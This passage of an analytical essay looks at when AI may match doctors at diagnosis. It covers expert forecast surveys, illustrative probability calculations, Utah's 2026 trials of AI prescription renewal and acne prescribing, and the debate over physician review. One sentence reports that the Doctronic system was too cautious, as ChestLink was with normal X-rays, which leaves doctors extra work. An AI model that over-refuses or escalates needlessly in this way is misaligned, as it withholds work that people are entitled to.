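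In 2016 the difference between regions was much larger. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Both groups published at the same conferences and read the same papers, so differences in their knowledge of AI are unlikely to explain the 44-year gap. Much of what these surveys measure is probably general optimism or pessimism.

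The forecasts have also moved suddenly. The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, while the date for automating all jobs moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT launched between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts. But the average forecast for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved by only one year, which suggests that respondents' mood about the distant future changed more than their view of what AI would do next. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two answered similarly to those from the added conferences, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

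Accuracy on short-term questions has not so far shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups did about equally well at predicting what AI would achieve in 2025. Someone can correctly predict next year's test scores and still misjudge how much more progress a machine needs to become generally intelligent.

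I would therefore treat 2047 and 2050 as rough measures of opinion, uncertain by at least a few decades. The surveys are better evidence that experts take the possibility of human-level AI this century seriously than they are evidence for any particular year.

### What doctors expect

AI researchers know more about AI than about medicine, so doctors' expectations are a useful comparison. *Physician Confidence in Artificial Intelligence* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports a May 2017 survey of Korean doctors and medical students. The survey drew 669 responses from about 3,000 invitations, which went mostly to graduates of one medical college and staff at its hospitals.

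Of the doctors surveyed, 44% agreed that AI was better at diagnosis than an experienced doctor, and 25% disagreed. But 79% would follow their own judgement if an AI's differed from it. Only 6% said they were familiar with AI, so many were probably reacting to the news that the program AlphaGo had recently beaten a Korean champion at Go, which had caused a sensation in Korea.

When the doctors were asked whether AI could replace them in their jobs, 35% agreed, 32% disagreed and 33% did neither. Oh and colleagues concluded that most doctors believed AI would not replace them, but their figures don't support this, since slightly fewer disagreed than agreed. The survey gave no date, so "could" may mean next year or in a century. Like the 24 doctors interviewed in Ghent, many of these doctors seem to have considered full automation possible without a firm view of when.

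Armitage (2023), a British family doctor, makes a more definite prediction in *The Moravec paradox and its application in health care*. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Armitage argues that doctors are wrong to take comfort from it, as they often do, by reasoning that AI may read scans but will never talk to patients well. He expects people to come to trust personal AIs that monitor their bodies and store details of their circumstances, so that machines will overtake doctors at gathering information and explaining bad news as well as at diagnosis. Human doctors would be left mainly with practical procedures and with ethical and legal work, until advances in robotics and changes in the law let machines take over those too.

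He gives no dates or data, and his personal AIs depend on sensors that many patients may not want. But he thinks doctors will keep hands-on work and legal responsibility the longest, which is plausible, and the progress of AI so far fits at least the first of these.

### Why a survey date is a ceiling and not a floor

Suppose the surveys were reliable. What would they imply about diagnosis? Three dates matter:

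- *G* is the year when a machine first has general human-level intelligence, in the sense of reasoning and learning as well as people do.
- *D* is the year when a machine first matches doctors across the full range of diagnosis.
- *H* is the year of HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people.

If the necessity claim is true, *D* can't come before *G*:

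*G* ≤ *D*

This gives the order in which general intelligence and full-range diagnosis arrive, but not the interval between them. A machine with general intelligence could presumably learn medicine, as students do, so full-range diagnosis ought to follow fairly soon. If a narrow system masters diagnosis first, the sufficiency claim limits the interval. Developers could adapt that system, or the methods that produced it, to other intellectual work, so general intelligence should follow soon. If both claims are true, the two arrive at about the same time.

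It is tempting to put the survey date in place of *G* and conclude that machines won't match doctors before 2047. But the surveys asked about *H*, which comes after *D*. Diagnosis is a task, and HLMI requires machines to do every task, so they must be able to diagnose by the time HLMI arrives:

*G* ≤ *D* ≤ *H*

The second part holds whether or not the necessity claim is true. If there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, the chance of full-range diagnosis by then must be at least 50%. The one exception would be any part of diagnosis where being human is itself an advantage, such as hearing a secret that a patient would tell only to a person, because the survey's instructions excluded such things.

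The interval between *G* and *H* could be long for two reasons. The first is that HLMI requires machines that can wire a house, operate on a patient and do everything else that people do with their hands. A machine could excel at diagnosis, law and mathematics for decades without these abilities, though it would still need a nurse to examine its patients.

The second is cost, because HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything, including work that people do for very little money. A diagnostic system that matched doctors but cost twice as much wouldn't meet the definition, though it might still be worth buying in a town with no doctor.

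LEAP's definition of AGI is closer to general intelligence, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. It is still too demanding in requiring 90th-percentile performance, which most doctors don't reach. But it is also too lenient, because a system has to beat professionals on only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, and the remaining 10% could include diagnosing the patients on whom the necessity claim depends. Full-range diagnosis could therefore arrive before or after LEAP's date of 2050. That date is the closest available estimate for *G*, and is probably somewhat late.

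### An illustration with made-up numbers

Most people are unsure whether the necessity claim is true. They can still forecast by estimating the chance of full-range diagnosis if the claim is true and if it is false, then weighting each estimate by how likely they think that case is.

Take somebody who gives the necessity claim a 50% chance of being true, and choose some future year. Suppose that if the claim is true, there is a 20% chance that machines will match doctors across the full range by that year, because general intelligence would have to come first. If the claim is false, suppose the chance is 90%, because a narrower system would do. The total is:

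0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the surveys. The 20% happens to match the chance of AGI by 2039 that follows from the LEAP experts' median forecasts. They gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does come this century, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The 90% is an optimistic figure for narrow systems.

The total depends heavily on how much somebody believes the claim:

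| Credence in the necessity claim | Chance of full-range diagnosis by the chosen year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83% |
| 25% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 27% |

Each additional 10 percentage points of belief in the claim lowers the forecast by 7 points. Two people who agree completely about AI progress could therefore forecast 83% and 27% only because they disagree about what diagnosis requires.

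But the disagreement matters less to people who expect general intelligence soon. If the chance in the first case is 60% instead of 20%, the total at even odds rises to 75%:

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.75

Each 10-point change in the belief that diagnosis is AI-complete then changes the forecast by only 3 points. Someone sure that general intelligence will arrive by the chosen year would have little reason to care whether diagnosis requires it. That position looks more reasonable than it did in 2016, given how early AI mastered the Putnam competition, so whether diagnosis is AI-complete may now matter less for predicting when it will be automated.

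The same numbers show what the year itself could teach us. Of the 55% chance of success, only 10 points come from the case in which the necessity claim is true. If machines did match doctors by that year, and we learned nothing else, belief in the claim should fall from 50% to about 18%:

0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

If they didn't, it should rise to about 89%, because failure was much more likely if the claim was true:

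0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

This is one way around the problem that both sides may predict the same success, since they can still disagree about how soon to expect it. But the update is only as reliable as the 20% and 90% figures, which the two sides would have to write down beforehand.

### Adding the deployment lag

All of these dates concern what machines could do. To forecast when they will routinely diagnose patients without a doctor, we have to add the deployment lag:

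year of routine use = year of capability + deployment lag

Diabetic eye screening answers a single question and has a regulator's permission and a billing code, yet the lag is already more than eight years, with no clear end. A system for the full range of diagnosis would raise harder questions about liability and supervision, so its lag could easily be longer. But it could also be shorter, because patients could use the system on phones they already have, while eye screening requires a special camera. A shortage of doctors would also give health services a strong reason to adopt it quickly.

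To continue the illustration, let the chosen year be 2035, so that there is a 55% chance of full-range diagnosis by then. Suppose there is also a 60% chance that the lag is ten years or less, whenever the capability arrives. The chance of routine use by 2045 is then at least 33%:

0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33

The probability is somewhat higher, because the capability might arrive in 2038 and spread within seven years. If the chance of a lag that short is only 30%, the probability falls to 16.5%. Halving the chance of a short lag lowers the result as much as halving the chance of the capability itself, so a forecast has to consider how quickly the capability would spread as well as when machines would be intelligent enough.

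AI researchers are not especially well placed to estimate the lag between human-level machine intelligence and automated healthcare. Grace and her co-authors acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI, and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists shows that even a great AI researcher can badly misjudge how AI will change hospitals. Health economists, regulators and insurers probably know more about the lag, but these surveys were not designed to collect their estimates.

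The sum also assumes clinics will wait for a machine that can handle every kind of patient. If they let a more limited machine treat simple complaints first, the lag for those visits would start before *D*. Routine use for sore throats and repeat prescriptions could then come years before any machine matches doctors across the full range, if someone authorizes it.

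## Utah's prescribing trials and the rules for AI that acts without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced the first American trial in which a state lets an AI system renew patients' prescriptions. In October it announced another, in which AI assesses people with acne and writes the first prescription. Doctors check every decision at the start of both trials, but the company running each trial can drop most of those checks if the results are good enough.

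### How Utah sets its own rules aside

American laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company whose product would otherwise break a state rule. The agreement relaxes the rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For medicine, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The office can extend an agreement twice, by 12 months each time, and can end it at any time.

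An agreement with the state gives a company much less than a licence gives a doctor. The state agrees only not to take certain enforcement actions. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne trial, forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Companies must carry insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or be able to pay for them themselves. Every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence, even if the doctor hasn't seen it.

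### Renewing old prescriptions

Doctronic, a company that also offers online appointments with doctors, runs the first trial. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how it works. The patient confirms their identity on a website, and a chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history. It checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy.

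The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) lists what else the chatbot has to check, including side effects, allergies, drug interactions and whether the drug is still working. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. If the patient's answers conflict or the case is too complex, it has to pass the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

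A second company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions only for psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. Its system must stop and call in a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. These rules are crude, like referring any patient whose cough lasts more than three weeks. The system has to detect suicidal thoughts and stop, but it doesn't have to work out why the patient has them.

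The early results from Doctronic are reassuring but limited. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and no disagreement between the system and its supervising doctors had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and the AI tended to be too cautious. ChestLink had the same tendency with normal X-rays, which is safe but leaves doctors with much of the work.

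The evidence from before the trial was weaker still. Doctronic's own scientists studied 500 online consultations and found that the system's diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time. The company also reported that the system's treatment plans matched physicians' 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Neither figure measures how well the system judges whether an old prescription still suits a patient. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

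On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial, which they had learned about only after the state agreed to it. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told Perrone that Doctronic's list of 190 drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

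The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. But it has since tightened the trial. It removed two drugs from the list, including a treatment for irregular heartbeats, and changed when Doctronic can apply to end this advance review. Originally, Doctronic could apply after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so easy renewals alone could have allowed it to apply for riskier drugs too. Now it needs 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs.

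### Prescribing for acne

Nolla Health's trial goes further, because no doctor has seen the patient first. It is open to adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. They download an app, confirm their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI rates the acne's severity and chooses from eight approved topical treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The process takes 10 to 15 minutes.

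The app has to block or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a medical reason to avoid the drugs. It also sends the case to a person if there are signs that the acne is getting worse. Patients can message a doctor at any time at no extra charge.

TechSpot's headline describes the AI as working "without direct human oversight", but that fits only the later stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two doctors must separately approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. The table compares the three trials:

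| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Assess acne and prescribe for it |
| Doctors check before the prescription goes out | At least 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check afterwards | Every prescription in the second phase | Next 1,000 requests | Every patient up to the 500th |
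| Doctors check a sample | Third phase | Every month | 10% every month, plus all side effects and referrals |

Nolla's system becomes autonomous at the second stage, when its prescriptions take effect before a doctor sees them. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Nolla doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

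Legion's standard is stricter. Doctors must agree with it on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000. But as with K Health's online visits, agreement doesn't guarantee that the decision is right, and a doctor may approve a prescription they wouldn't have written themselves.

The trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If none of Nolla's first 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three still allows a true rate of up to 0.6%:

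3 / 500 = 0.006

That would be alarming for a blood thinner, but it matters less for acne treatments because doctors already know a lot about their side effects. Nolla's chief executive says the side effects are limited to skin irritation or dryness.

Acne is also mostly a closed question, because somebody who downloads an acne app has usually decided what the problem is, much as IDx-DR's patients already know they have diabetes. Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is larger and harder to undo. Its director, Zach Boyd, has suggested pink eye and urinary infections as other suitable tasks, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). So Utah is choosing tasks partly because they are routine and partly because mistakes do little damage. An intellectually simple task can still be tested late if mistakes could do serious harm.

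### What the FDA regulates

Utah can waive only its own rules. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA reviewed IDx-DR as a device. Doctronic's executives consider their chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state control, but some experts think it should count as a device. The executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought FDA permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

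The FDA's usual approach suits a product like IDx-DR, which answers one question and can give only a few answers, so a trial can measure how often each is wrong. A language model can answer any question in any words, so nobody can test every use. In 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its ideas included a pilot route for these devices and judging them by competency, which would be closer to how examiners assess a trainee doctor.

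An examiner can test a trainee on a few dozen cases because human skills tend to go together. A doctor who reliably recognises a stroke will rarely miss a severe asthma attack. ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke as an emergency, but in most of its answers it underestimated how urgent the asthma attack was. A competency test for AI would therefore need many more cases than one for people, and probably different ones.

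In August the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, called for oversight based on risk. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that other groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be held responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

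### Liability and payment

An autonomous system makes decisions for which a doctor would otherwise have been legally liable. Utah's solution is to keep a doctor's name on the prescriptions. In the last stage of the acne trial, nearly 90% of them could carry the name of a doctor who never looked at them. That gives the patient somebody to sue, but doctors may be reluctant to put their names to thousands of decisions they didn't make. Alternatively, the manufacturer could accept liability, as IDx-DR's does.

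Payment rules were also designed for work done by clinicians. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, bases its fees largely on the clinician's time and effort, the costs of running a practice, and malpractice insurance. When software makes the diagnosis, there is no clinician's time to pay for, and the cost of developing the software doesn't fit easily into the other two categories. Autonomous eye screening has its own billing code, but a system that handled hundreds of medical complaints would need hundreds of codes or a different way of paying. Insurers might also worry about the volume of bills from a service that runs around the clock.

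Nolla avoids the problem by charging patients $4.99 a month. That can hardly pay for two doctors to review every new prescription, so the price probably makes sense only if most of the reviews stop. Doctors' time costs money, so companies could save by referring fewer patients to them, although Utah's AI office says its agreements give companies nothing to gain by doing so. The monthly reports on referrals are therefore worth watching.

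### Licensing AI as if it were a doctor

In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that regulators license clinical AI. Utah's slides for its medical board outline one way this could work. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would keep enforcing standards afterwards. The stages of Utah's trials already resemble a residency, the period in which a new doctor treats patients under supervision.

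A licence could solve a problem with Utah's present method, which is that each agreement covers one product and a short list of tasks. INTERNIST-1 covered more than 500 diseases. If each needed its own trial, with at least 12 weeks before the final stage, as for acne, testing them one after another would take about 115 years:

500 × 12 weeks = 6,000 weeks ≈ 115 years

Regulators could run many trials at once, and Utah's slides mention about 40 new proposals. Still, approving AI one disease at a time would be a slow way to cover everything doctors diagnose. A broad licence would be faster, but the regulator would have to trust the system with diseases nobody had tested it on, which raises the earlier problem of sampling unusual cases. A limited licence, like the ones some nurses hold, would be easier to justify.

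Licensing software also differs from licensing a person. A careless doctor harms their own patients, but a flaw in a widely used model could affect every patient with the same condition on the same day. Updates can also change how the model behaves, so the regulator would have to decide which ones require a new examination.

Bressman thinks that Utah has effectively given a machine a medical licence, and that the machine should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Elsewhere, Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. Its health policy director told Perrone that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Health workers may have those fears, but that doesn't answer Smith's point about ulcers and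 blood thinners.

### Whether a doctor's review makes care worse

Utah's trials treat review by a doctor as a safeguard that can be relaxed once the AI has proved reliable. Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that this review may do harm. They identify five mental tasks in medicine: drawing out relevant information, forming a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They believe AI already rivals or beats doctors at all five, and expect AI alone to provide the best care in some of this work by 2030.

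Their argument about review is that once AI is consistently better than people, a person who tries to correct it will spoil more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewing doctor fixes 4 of its 10 mistakes but wrongly changes 5 of its 90 correct answers:

90 + 4 − 5 = 89

The review has made the results slightly worse. If the doctor had wrongly changed only 2 correct answers, the total would have risen to 92. Review gets harder to justify as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers that the doctor could wrongly change. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally. A doctor who catches one fatal error may be worth having even if they also make several needless changes to skin cream prescriptions.

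Vinod Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel have commercial reasons to favour autonomous AI. Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm, Khosla Ventures, invested early in OpenAI and promotes the essay on its website. Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, has also worked as a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare companies. Randomised trials can test parts of their argument, so these interests aren't a reason to dismiss it.

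*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports one of the best-known trials of doctors using a language model. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult vignettes from the set that Berner and colleagues used in 1994. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Markers gave points for the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each disease, and the next steps. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

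So the doctors who used GPT-4 lost most of the advantage it had on its own, as Emanuel and colleagues would predict. But the doctors had no special training in how to use it, while the researchers had written careful instructions for the model when it worked alone. The doctors were also consulting a chatbot, which is a different job from checking a finished plan.

A second trial by the same group, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, tested patient management with 92 doctors and five cases. This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, though they spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

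| | Effect of giving doctors GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (50 doctors) | +2 points, not significant | Well ahead of doctors without it |
| Management (92 doctors) | +6.5 points | About level with doctors who used it |

Together, the trials are good evidence that adding a doctor doesn't automatically improve on AI alone, but only mixed evidence that it makes results worse. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, which probably helps Emanuel and colleagues' argument. However, both trials used written cases, so the doctors had no information that the AI lacked.

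In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that the essay relies too much on measures of process, such as whether a diagnosis matches an expert's. He points out that hospitals have often improved such measures without making patients healthier. His main example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which clinicians using AI made decisions that looked better, but their treatments failed about as often as those of clinicians without it. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how AI would have done without a clinician, but it supports his demand for comparisons that track patient outcomes.

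The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to emphasise that AI should assist doctors, and has warned that prescription renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". AI alone could still be a great improvement for people who can't get an appointment at all. Wachter wrote the licensing proposal with Emanuel, so people who agree that AI needs a licence may still disagree about whether a doctor should supervise it.

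The 2030 forecast is decades earlier than the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence. If both dates are right, AI will do much of a doctor's mental work long before it is generally intelligent, which would count heavily against the stronger claim that most visits need general intelligence. But the forecast covers five tasks and the quality of care, not when insurers will pay for AI care or states will allow it.

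### Delays that don't depend on intelligence

If researchers showed that diagnosis doesn't require general intelligence, and that a cheap, narrow system could match doctors across the full range of diagnoses, automation would no longer have to wait for human-level AI. The system would still need permission from the states, and perhaps the FDA. Utah's staged reviews suggest that even a low-risk task takes months to approve, and that each riskier group of drugs or diseases would require reviews with more patients. Regulators could shorten the process by accepting evidence from other states or granting broader licences.

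Somebody would also have to accept liability for decisions that no doctor made, and insurers would have to pay for work that no clinician did. Lawmakers could settle both questions quickly if they wanted to, but the slow uptake of eye screening suggests this may not be enough, because clinics would still have to change how their staff work.

Prescription renewals and skin complaints could be automated years before visits that need a physical examination, even if the system were equally good at diagnosis in both cases. An acne patient can scan their own face, but many other patients would still need a nurse to examine them, and nurses are also scarce.

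A machine with full human-level intelligence would face nearly all of these delays too. It might help its makers prepare the evidence faster, but it couldn't make a patient's side effects appear sooner, and it would still need a regulator's permission to prescribe.
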